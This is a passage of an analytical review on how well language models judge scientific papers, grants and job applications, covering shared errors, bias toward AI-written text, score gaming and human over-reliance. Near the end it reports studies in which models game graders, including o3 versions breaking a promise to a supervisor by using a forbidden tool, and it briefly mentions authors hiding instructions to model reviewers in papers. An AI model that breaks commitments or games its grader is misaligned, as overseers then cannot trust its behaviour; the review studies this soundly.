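Requiring all the models to agree makes a stricter filter. The "la Caixa" Foundation flags proposals this way, and *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies panels that accept database code only when every model approves it. Shared errors make the filter less effective but don't make it useless. Suppose two models each wrongly flag 10% of good proposals. If their errors were independent, both would flag only 1% of good proposals, but with a correlation of 0.391 both would flag about 4.5%. Unanimity is weak evidence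 that a decision is right, although disagreement can still be a useful reason to ask a person to review it.

People also need to compare the models' scores with experts' scores, because models can agree with one another and still differ from experts. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used three models from different companies to score AI diagnoses, because there were too many for a panel of doctors to score. The three models agreed closely, but a comparison with 300 scores from expert panels showed that they were consistently stricter than the doctors, which the researchers could then adjust for.

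A model may add more to a panel of people than to a panel of models. Kim and colleagues found that a second human reviewer repeated 26% of the first one's points and that a model repeated 27%. Replacing one human reviewer with a model therefore barely reduced the variety of points, but each further replacement would reduce it more because the models' points overlap heavily with one another.

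## Which kinds of quality models judge well and which they miss

Averaging several models' scores doesn't remove the mistakes they share, so it matters which judgments those mistakes affect. Models do best on judgments that can be checked against the paper, such as whether a set of percentages adds up to 100. They are fairly good at separating weak work from sound work, worse at ranking papers of similar quality, and least reliable at picking out the best few.

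### Finding checkable errors

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The four types of error were citations that misreport a source, wrong numbers, wrong mathematics, and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the results. The errors ranged from subtle (a changed decimal) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100). The table covers some of the twelve reviewing systems and shows the share of errors each one found. Its results by error type are for astrophysics only.

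| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All, astrophysics | All, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% | 51% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 9% | 53% | 50% | 51% | 41% | not tested |

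Skepthical is the researchers' own tool, and the long prompt contains its full instructions. The tool also retrieves the cited papers, runs code to check numbers and uses algebra software to check equations. Retrieval helped a lot in astrophysics, where a model often needs the cited paper to detect that a sentence misreports it. Retrieval made no clear difference in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature in training.

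Some models found far more errors when given longer instructions. When the prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 12% of the astrophysics errors, about a third of what it found with the long prompt. GPT-5.5 found about 60% either way. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run programs, wrote no scripts to check the papers with the short prompt. With the long one it wrote 21, and its detection rate in astrophysics rose from 29% to 61%.

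Agreement with human scores is poor evidence that a system has checked a paper for errors. The Stanford tool's scores match a human reviewer's about as closely as a second human's would, but the tool missed more than half of the planted errors. It reads only the first 15 pages of a paper, which may explain some of the misses.

On unaltered copies of the papers, fewer than 10% of most systems' criticisms were clearly false. Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so an editor should have someone check them before acting on them. Other models decided which criticisms were right, and a person checked the scoring of detections for only one paper. No human reviewers took part, so nobody knows whether people would have found more of the errors.

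Models can also find errors that authors made by accident. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested this on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors that had led to corrections or retractions. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of the errors. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 90%. In a survey of authors who tried an earlier version before submitting to ICML, 35% said it had found a significant gap in their theory, but only 65% said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. The tool doesn't rank papers or give subjective assessments.

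Weaker models do much worse. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two of them on 145 verified errors. The models found 12% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22% with one that told them to verify the manuscript's claims. With the ordinary prompt, neither model ever noticed that a manuscript had reversed a trend.

The errors a model lists are also a poor measure of a paper's quality. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open models claimed to find "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, and one did so in almost all of them. A spot check found that some of the claims were wrong and others were right but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Models can miss important criticisms too. In Kim and colleagues' study, three models together made only 59% of the human criticisms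 that scientists had given top marks for correctness, significance and evidence.

### Separating weak work from sound work

*Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coarse and fine grading with data from H1 Connect, a service on which biomedical experts recommend published articles. For coarse grading, models had to separate 4,994 articles that at least three experts had recommended from 4,538 that none had. For fine grading, they had to sort 15,000 recommended articles into "good", "very good" and "exceptional". The best model, trained on past examples, got more than 80% of the coarse grades right, but every model got fewer than half of the fine grades right.

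Guessing would get about 50% of the coarse grades right and 33% of the fine ones. Kappa, which corrects for guessing, was about 0.6 for the best model on coarse grading and below 0.25 for every model on fine grading.

The design of the study exaggerates this contrast. The coarse test leaves out articles with one or two recommendations, which are presumably the hardest to place. The fine grades each came from a single expert, so even a perfect judge of quality would often have disagreed with them. Wu and colleagues also gave the models only abstracts for the fine grading. An article may also have no recommendations because no expert happened to read it. The coarse test therefore had the models separate admired articles from ordinary published ones, which is a different task from catching bad work.

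Models can make a similar distinction from full conference papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three models review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 on similar topics. The conference had accepted a third as talks ("orals") and a third as posters, and rejected the rest. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both gave accepted papers a median score of 6 and rejected papers a 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's medians were 8 and 6. Gemini gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, which means "accept, good paper".

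### Ordering work of similar quality

ICLR's scale had six scores: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. People used all of them, but none of the three models gave a 0 or a 10. Other studies have also found that models' scores vary less than people's. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, the standard deviation of GPT-5's scores was 1.0, compared with 1.9 for human reviewers.

Like leniency, a narrow scale does no harm if the papers stay in the same order. But when a model has only a few scores to choose from and avoids the highest and lowest, many papers tie. If 40 good papers all get a 6, an editor can't use the scores to choose ten of them.

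A model can also look accurate by mostly choosing scores near the middle of the scale. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, asked open models whether each paper came from a journal in the first, second, third or fourth quarter of its field's ranking. The models mostly chose the middle two quarters. The best model chose the correct quarter for 35% of 200 papers, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In a pilot with 80 papers, the best method came within one quarter of the right answer 78% of the time, but always answering "second quarter" would achieve 75% on an evenly divided set.

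The best result for a model on fine grading comes from working papers in economics and social science rather than conference papers. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate these working papers and publishes the evaluations. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro the same criteria and had it rate 45 of the papers from 0 to 100. Its overall ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.517 with the experts' averages. Comparing the model with an average gives it an advantage, and correcting for this lowers the correlation to 0.444, almost the same as the 0.432 between two experts.

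By this measure, GPT-5 Pro ordered the papers about as well as another expert would. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which gives more weight to extreme ratings, was lower between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' averages (0.342) than between two experts (0.565). This fits the study's finding that GPT-5 Pro tended to give middling ratings to papers that the experts rated very high or very low. With 45 papers, both comparisons are imprecise. Some of the papers were well known, so the model may have learned about their reception in training, although the prompt told it to ignore such knowledge.

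### Recognising the exceptional

A model can agree closely with a panel overall and still choose the wrong winners. Suppose a jury ranks ten books and awards prizes to the top two:

| Jury's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rank | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 30, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × 30 / (10 × 99) = 0.82. The model puts 39 of the 45 pairs of books in the right order. Yet it gives both prizes to the wrong books, because all six of its mistakes involve the jury's top two.

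The problem gets worse as the pool grows. If a model matched the panel's ranking of 1,000 submissions except that it shuffled the top 100 at random, the correlation would still be about 0.999, but its top ten would contain, on average, just one of the panel's top ten.

In the study of 300 ICLR papers, human reviewers' median rating was 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for talks. None of the three models reliably scored the two groups differently. For talks, GPT-5.4 and Claude each had a median score of 6, below the human median, while Gemini's was 8.

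Like Baumann and colleagues' comparison, this one favours the human reviewers, because each paper's rating averaged several reviews and the organisers had seen those reviews. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledge that the result shows that the model's judgements did not agree with the conference's choices, and that a model might still recognise excellent science. Testing a held-out reviewer the same way would show how much of the gap is real.

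In a larger test, *From Replication to Redesign*, the study of pairwise comparisons, had GPT-4o mini rank 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024 and then filled the same number of places as the conference. The model and the conference each chose 86 papers for talks, and only six were on both lists. The model would have rejected 41 of the conference's 86.

Two human committees may agree little better than GPT-4o mini and a committee do. At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees' lists of their top 29 and 25 papers had only three papers in common. Random lists would share about one paper in both cases, so these figures don't show that GPT-4o mini is worse than a second committee at finding the top papers.

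The evidence against the model is clearer for acceptances as a whole. The model accepted 41% of the papers that people had accepted, a rate described in the study as roughly on par with the roughly 50% agreement between NeurIPS committees. But ICLR accepted 31% of papers and the NeurIPS committees 23%, so more of the overlap at ICLR was due to chance. The study's figures give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.14, compared with 0.34 for the NeurIPS committees.

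Choosing literature for a review is a similar task. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, collected 280 papers on how food systems change. Two researchers agreed on the 31 most relevant, and Anthropic's Claude also picked 31. Only six papers, about 20%, were on both lists, and random picks would have shared three or four. Claude's review of its own selection was mainstream and politically neutral. Its review of the researchers' selection, which included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, was more critical and paid more attention to power.

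Lahlou and colleagues see the small overlap as an indirect sign that models favour mainstream work. A simpler explanation could be that the researchers discussed their criteria and settled their disagreements before agreeing on a list, and Claude took no part in this. The researchers' separate ratings had a kappa of only 0.31, so their individual top 31s might also have differed a good deal from each other.

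Models did much better in a test with essays. In *I've Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply*, the blogger philosophybear used entries to a review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten, where readers vote for the best. Two Claude models, Haiku and Opus, scored 57 essays two at a time, with ten pairings for each essay. The models' averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking. Four of the five finalists in the sample were in the models' top five, and the other came 19th.

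The sample contained none of the contest's winners, because they were too long or their authors had withdrawn them. It also included 20 essays from outside the contest's top 50, which made the finalists easier to spot. The combined votes of many readers are also probably easier to predict than the opinion of three specialists. The experiment is still good evidence that models could help a publisher find promising work among many unsolicited manuscripts, but it doesn't show that they could choose a prizewinner.

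### Novelty and prestige

In *From Replication to Redesign*, people's top picks also had more unusual topics than GPT-4o mini's at all five conferences, and the difference was statistically significant at three. The researchers measured how unusual a topic was by how far the paper's abstract was in meaning from the most similar one at the same conference.

The model's picks were also more concentrated in a few institutions. At ICLR 2024, ten institutions supplied 37.2% of its top papers, compared with 26.7% of those people chose. At ICLR 2023, the figures were 43.8% and 27.0%. The researchers gave the model each paper's title, abstract, captions and main text, so its picks may reflect features common in papers from leading institutions, such as larger experiments, rather than the institutions' names.

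To test the effect of names directly, Shen and colleagues showed five models each transplantation paper with a prestigious affiliation, with a less prestigious one, and with none. No model's answers changed significantly, although one model's result was close (p = 0.054). Removing the authors' names, as many conferences do, may therefore not prevent a model from favouring leading institutions if the preference comes from the content.

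Differences in which subjects the model and people accepted may explain some of the difference in novelty. GPT-4o mini accepted 56% of robotics papers, compared with people's 32%, but only 12% of learning theory papers, compared with people's 50%. It may have rejected more theory papers because it couldn't follow the mathematics. Current models are far better at mathematics, so the gap on theory papers may have narrowed.

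Stronger models might also judge novelty better. One of The Unjournal's criteria is how far a paper advances knowledge. Two experts' ratings on it correlated at just 0.179, so another expert's ratings should correlate with the experts' average at about 0.23. GPT-5 Pro's ratings correlated with that average at 0.459. With 45 papers, a gap of this size could still be chance, but if models couldn't recognise novelty, one would expect them to do worse than an expert. In the essay contest, philosophybear found no clear sign that the models penalised bold claims or unpopular views, though that check was exploratory and relied on ratings by other Claude models.

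Models also differ in how readily they call work new. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviews, the reviewing system SEA took the authors' side in 83% of its claims about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers and 41% for DeepReview, another system. Agreeing that work is new is easier to defend than denying it, because a reviewer who denies it has to find the earlier paper. A model that gives nearly every paper the same verdict on novelty does little to identify original work, whichever verdict it gives.

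### Whether human panels do any better

Panels may undervalue novelty too. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, the human reviewers would have removed an unusual project that later won a grant. But in *From Replication to Redesign*, people chose more unusual topics than the model did from the same submissions. If panels already favour familiar work, replacing them with this model would make the problem worse.

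The study measures novelty by how unusual a paper's topic is, not by whether its idea is new, so a brilliant solution to a popular problem counts as familiar and a routine method applied to an obscure problem counts as novel. People may even overrate unusual topics. At ICLR 2024, the papers the model accepted averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for the papers people accepted and 8.6 expected from choosing at random.

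Citations can't settle this, however, because they are biased in both directions. Acceptance makes a paper more visible, which favors the papers people chose. Popular topics have more researchers who might cite a paper, which probably favors the model's choices. Averages also hide breakthroughs, which matter most for novelty. A panel that takes risks may pick more breakthroughs and more failures than a cautious model, and end up with the same average.

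A fairer test would follow only the submissions that the panel and the model disagreed about. A funder could set aside part of its budget for proposals drawn by lot from those that only the panel ranked highly and those that only the model ranked highly. Both groups would get the same money and similar attention. Years later, the funder could compare how many projects in each group had produced a result that other researchers replicated, a method that others adopted, or a paper among the most cited on its topic. If the panel's group had more of these successes, the panel would have recognised something that the model missed. If the model's group did at least as well, the reply would be right.

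Some projects already plan to check AI judgments against later events. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system for assessing novelty and proposes to track how its assessments relate to acceptance decisions and later impact. The Unjournal's experts and GPT-5 Pro both predict how good a journal each paper will appear in. But other human reviewers decide acceptances and journal placements, so a model can do well on these measures by predicting what panels like. Only later use of the work could reveal originality that panels overlook.

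Such a test would take many projects as well as a lot of time, since breakthroughs are rare. If 4% of the panel's choices and 2% of the model's led to breakthroughs, a funder would need about 1,100 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The "la Caixa" Foundation made 34 biomedical grants in 2025, so a test of this size would require many funders to pool their results.

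## What happens to the scores once people and models aim for them

Researchers usually test a model's scores on past submissions, whose authors had no reason to tailor their work to the model. Once a journal or funder adopts the scores, authors have a reason to learn what the model rewards. The mix of submissions may also change, and the company behind the model may update it. Any of these changes can make the scores less accurate.

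Suppose a score is the sum of two things, the quality of the research and the polish of the writing, which vary equally from paper to paper. If good researchers also tend to write well, with a correlation of 0.6 between quality and polish, the score's correlation with quality is √((1 + 0.6) / 2) = 0.89. Now suppose some authors start using AI writing tools, and polish is no longer correlated with quality. The score's correlation with quality drops to √(1 / 2) = 0.71, even though the model hasn't changed. The drop happens because authors use the tools unevenly. If every paper became equally polished, the scores would rank papers by quality alone.

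### Improvement, presentation and manipulation

Scores can rise because papers get better. An author who expects a model to check the statistics may redo an analysis and correct a mistake. Another author may explain the same research more clearly, which helps readers but doesn't make the findings stronger. Authors can also manipulate the score without improving the research or the explanation, for example by adding claims that the data don't support. Some authors hide instructions to the model in their papers, and ICML rejects papers that do this.

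How easily a score can be manipulated depends on what it measures. If a program checks whether percentages add up, the obvious way to pass is to correct them. An overall quality rating is easier to influence through style.

Baumann and colleagues had AI models rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 papers without adding any new experiments, and then had three models score both versions. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and scoring model, the scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

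That is enough to change many decisions. Suppose a conference accepts the top 30% of papers by model score, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1, about the same as GPT-5's on another set of ICLR papers. If only one author gains 0.45 points, that author's average chance of acceptance rises from 30% to about 47%. The ranking wouldn't change if every paper gained the same amount, but some scores fell after rewriting, and the newer of the two rewriting models produced larger gains, so authors with better tools would have an advantage.

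It is less clear how much of the gain came from manipulation. Baumann and colleagues found that most of the changes were stylistic, and that the more substantial ones were mostly interpretations that the results didn't support. But they based this on the edits, not on experts' ratings of both versions, so clearer writing may explain part of the gain. They reply that uniform writing would be a problem even if it were clearer. The average similarity between the papers' abstracts and introductions rose by 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. This measure responds to wording as well as meaning, so the increase doesn't show that the ideas became more alike.

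### A preference for AI-written text

A model may favor people who write with AI even if those people aren't trying to get a high score from it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before AI writing tools were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, using the facts in the rest of it. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one.

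After the researchers adjusted for length, style and other signs of quality, the five larger models chose their own summaries 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the human ones. GPT-4o had the largest gap, 82 points, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time. People also compared a sample of the summaries, and the three models in this check still chose their own when people thought the human version was better.

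Much of this seems to be a preference for AI writing in general. GPT-4o, for example, preferred summaries by another model, DeepSeek-V3, to its own. An applicant who writes without AI may therefore be at a disadvantage whichever model the employer uses.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list, depending on the occupation. The preference was found in an experiment, but the effect on hiring was only simulated, without any employers. Every pool contained a human and an AI version of the same five candidates.

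Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82 points to 61, and that of Meta's Llama 3.3 from 79 to 30. A majority vote between GPT-4o and two much smaller models reduced GPT-4o's preference to 30. But a smaller bias does not prove better judgment. Replacing the two smaller models with coin tosses would have reduced the preference to 41, because the coins would outvote GPT-4o a quarter of the time.

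The models in the hiring study are old, but newer ones show a similar preference in academic writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed sections from high-quality papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements. When the same two models compared the replacements with the originals, they chose the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With an AI-written rubric, they scored the AI version higher every time. The researchers treat the experts' originals as better, which is plausible but not certain for every section.

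### A different pool of submissions

Authors can make a score less accurate without knowing that it exists. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and looked for word patterns typical of AI in their abstracts. After authors started using AI, their output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the archive, relative to similar authors who didn't use it.

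The relationship between complex writing and publication also changed. Among papers without signs of AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to appear in a journal or at a conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores at ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. These are correlations, and the data end in June 2024, but they show how a model trained on older papers could misjudge newer ones. If the correlation between polish and quality in the earlier example fell to −0.3, the score's correlation with quality would drop to 0.59.

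Something similar has happened to job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) measures how well freelancers' proposals fit the job. The average score was 5.16 before AI tools spread and 11.88 for proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, and proposals stopped being a useful sign of ability. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that people who already tailored their cover letters well gained least from such a tool, which narrows the differences between applicants. Employers may rely instead on things that are harder to fake. In research, Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will turn to authors' reputations and institutions.

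Human panels may also respond to AI-assisted writing. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied successful and unsuccessful grant applications from two large American universities. At the NIH, applications with strong signs of AI writing were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than those with weak signs. There was no clear difference at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research outside medicine.

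At both the NSF and the NIH, applications with more signs of AI were more similar to projects that the agency had funded the year before. Among funded projects, those with strong signs of AI ranked lower for distinctiveness than those with weak signs, by about five percentile points at the NSF and four at the NIH. Wording alone probably doesn't explain this, because distinctiveness hardly changed when Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021.

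These findings are also correlations. The study compares each researcher's applications with that person's other applications, so lasting differences between researchers can't explain the result. But a researcher might use AI more for routine projects, which could be more familiar and easier to fund. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian says that, as far as the team knows, the agencies rely on human reviewers, and that the team can only speculate about the cause. Perhaps AI helps applicants fit the template that reviewers expect.

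The NIH projects with strong signs of AI also led to about 5% more publications, with no clear increase in highly cited ones. A funder that trained a model on these decisions might teach it to prefer safe, productive projects. Retraining it on each new round of awards could strengthen that preference.

### When the score trains another model

A developer could also use a model judge's scores to train a writing assistant. The assistant writes many drafts, the judge scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to write drafts like those that scored well. This training can exploit weaknesses in the judge that no author would notice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automated process for improving an AI agent ended up exploiting its judge's bias towards certain keywords, although nobody had told it about them.

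*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that when a score is used for training, its accuracy matters most among the best outputs. Suppose a score is half quality and half random error, and a developer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts. On average, half of that draft's lead over a typical draft will be error. Training can make this worse if raising the score is easier than writing well.

The Meta researchers tried to fix the judge by having an AI model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics, to make the experts' sections score higher than the AI ones. On papers not used in the revisions, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the AI average fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The early rubrics rewarded sections that tried to cover the whole paper, while the later ones rewarded leaving out what didn't belong. This is promising, but the check used only five papers, and the new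 rubrics may partly penalise an AI style rather than bad writing. Li and colleagues propose repeating the revision as the writing model improves, since a fixed rubric would give the model a fixed target.

Training may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that is trying to do what its developers want.

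The researchers therefore gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only with a certain editing tool, and made them promise a supervisor not to use it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the results for an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run, which included no safety training.

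| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style in four versions from the same run. Later versions sided more with the grader on average, although the trend was weaker and less certain on some tasks.

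Experiments showed the effect of the beliefs, but the claim that more training increases reward-seeking rests on a comparison of versions from a single run. Some support also comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a setting that rewarded cheating on coding tests. One of them shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The tests show why high scores alone can't reveal whether an assistant trained on a journal's scores is trying to write a good paper or to please the judge. Most of them were short coding tasks, so they don't show how such an assistant would behave.

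### What a fixed test set can and cannot detect

An organisation can keep a fixed set of past submissions with human ratings and have the model score them again from time to time. Because the papers stay the same, a change in the scores beyond the usual random variation must come from the model or its instructions. If an update raises the average from 6.0 to 6.8 but ranks the papers in the same order, a journal can raise its acceptance threshold. If the new scores agree less with the human ratings, the journal can keep using the old version, provided the model's supplier still offers it.

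A fixed set of old papers can't show how authors have adapted to a model's scores, because it contains none of their new papers. The model could match reviewers as well as ever on the old papers but have become useless on this year's. The average score of new submissions doesn't show whether the model still works either, since that average could rise because of better research, better writing or manipulation.

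The organisation could add rewritten copies of old papers to the set and check whether their scores rise even though the research hasn't changed. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to test a system for manipulation before using it. Such tests can catch known tricks, but not ones that authors discover later.

A test set also becomes less reliable once a model has been tuned or trained on it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an AI judge that developers tuned on ten cases, and it learned to fit those cases rather than human judgment in general. An organisation should therefore keep some of its rated submissions away from anyone who adjusts the model. If the papers and their reviews are public, a later model may also have been trained on them, which would make an update look better than it is.

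The organisation needs new human ratings, for example from random audits, to find out how the model does on new submissions. But if polished writing sways people as well as the model, their scores will still agree. To test for this, the organisation could give experts either the original or a rewritten version of the same paper, without saying which, and ask them to rate the research. If the rewritten versions get higher ratings for the same research, the human ratings have the same weakness as the model's.

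## What human review adds after a model has scored

New human ratings can expose problems with a model's scores only if the reviewers judge for themselves. Many organisations show reviewers the model's recommendation and ask them to correct it. Reviewers who trust the model too much will repeat its mistakes, and the organisation will wrongly treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

### Following the model or correcting it

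*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports an experiment with MIT Solve on how people use a model's advice. The researchers randomly chose 48 of the 531 applications to MIT Solve's 2024 health equity competition. They asked 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, judges and affiliates) and 156 community screeners, mostly business students, to decide which of them should pass the first round.

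MIT Solve screens applications on five criteria. Three are factual: whether the project has at least a prototype, addresses the challenge, and uses technology. Its screeners regard the other two as matters of opinion: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4 assessed 48 applications on each criterion and recommended passing 20.

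Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no recommendation, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or GPT-4's recommendation with written reasons. Each application had a timer of two and a half minutes. The table shows the share of applications they passed.

| GPT-4's advice | No recommendation | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
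| Fail on facts | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on matters of opinion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |
| All applications | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Screeners who saw GPT-4's advice were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an application, and the effect was similar for experts and community screeners. Seeing GPT-4's written reasons made screeners about 12 points more likely to follow its advice, but only when it recommended rejection on a matter of opinion.

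Rejecting more applications is not necessarily a mistake, because MIT Solve normally removes about half at this stage and people without advice removed only a third. Over-reliance means accepting a model's recommendation when your own judgment would have been better, so detecting it requires a separate measure of quality.

Lane and colleagues used ratings by outside judges for this, but the result has changed between versions of the paper. In the version above, people who saw only the recommendation chose better applications than those who saw no advice or who also saw reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that both kinds of advice improved decisions across a sample of 3,002, and that adding reasons did not improve them further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than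 good*, quotes a newer version in which the recommendation improved decisions only when shown without reasons. The reasons also led people to reject more applications that an independent panel of experts thought should advance.

The versions therefore differ on whether advice with reasons is better than no advice. But none found that adding reasons to a recommendation improved decisions, and the newest gives direct evidence of over-reliance.

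One explanation is that people read the reasons instead of checking the application. When GPT-4 gave reasons for rejecting an application on factual grounds, screeners who clicked around the page more were more likely to overrule it. The odds of passing the application were 33% higher with about 2.7 times as many clicks. This is only a correlation, and people who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to find evidence for their view. On matters of opinion, screeners who clicked more were not more likely to overrule GPT-4.

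The experiment covers 48 applications to one competition, and the time limit may have encouraged screeners to follow the advice. Screeners in every condition could open an AI-written summary of the application, so the comparison group was not entirely free of AI. A newer model might give better advice, which would make following it less harmful, but its mistakes might be harder to spot.

MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that AI advice brought reviewers closer to expert evaluations and helped novices most. It also warns that persuasive reasons from the AI may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential. MIT Solve received more than 2,900 applications in 2025, which would have taken over 190 hours to screen by hand. Its tool halved that time, saving about two and a half weeks of one person's work.

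### Reasons that a reader can check

Written reasons can also help people catch mistakes. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues with two kinds of problem. In the first, however, where people chose the shape that completed a visual pattern, those who saw an AI's answer with a written explanation avoided 16.2% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the answer with its estimated probability of being right. Each group had only 20 people, and the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

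Written explanations worked much better on logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while people who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right and avoided 47.5% of its mistakes.

A likely reason is that readers can check an explanation of an argument against the text, while a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check. The two experiments also used different models and styles of explanation, so this isn't certain. But it fits the MIT Solve result. A reviewer can quickly check a claim that a project has no prototype, but has no similar fact to look up when a model writes that an application isn't good enough.

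An organisation could require the model to point to a passage, number or equation for each criticism. It could also ask the model for the case on both sides. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites a fact-checking study in which people relied less on a model's wrong answers when they saw evidence for and against each claim.

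Overruling a model more often does not necessarily make reviewers' decisions more accurate. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a study in which people overruled an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender rather than factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their decisions to overrule it were no more accurate.

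People and models together seem to write better critiques than either does alone. In *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski had 73 people rate reviews of 100 manuscripts from 0 to 5. Human reviews averaged 3.3 and GPT-4's averaged 3.1, but reviews by people working with GPT-4 averaged 3.9. The best combination scored 4.2 and used a tool from the researchers' own company. The ratings measure how good the reviews seemed, not whether the reviewers reached better decisions about the manuscripts.

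### Judging before or after seeing the score

After the MIT Solve experiment, several screeners suggested that they should form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment didn't test this, but one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments provides some indirect evidence. In it, 27 people answered each visual puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, when their accuracy did not improve.

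In the larger visual experiment, people who saw the AI's answer from the start got 53.5% to 60.5% right, compared with 24.6% for people who worked alone, a gain of 29 to 36 points. In the other experiment, where people answered before seeing the AI's answer, the gain was only 13 points. The two experiments had different participants, so this is weak evidence, but people may well stick to an answer they have already given. Doing so would protect them from the model's mistakes but also make them ignore good advice.

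When reviewers score before seeing the model's score, the organisation can also record how their scores change afterwards. If reviewers usually move towards the model's score, and an independent panel thinks their first scores were better, the organisation has measured over-reliance directly. Without the first score, it can't tell whether a reviewer agreed with the model or accepted its score without checking.

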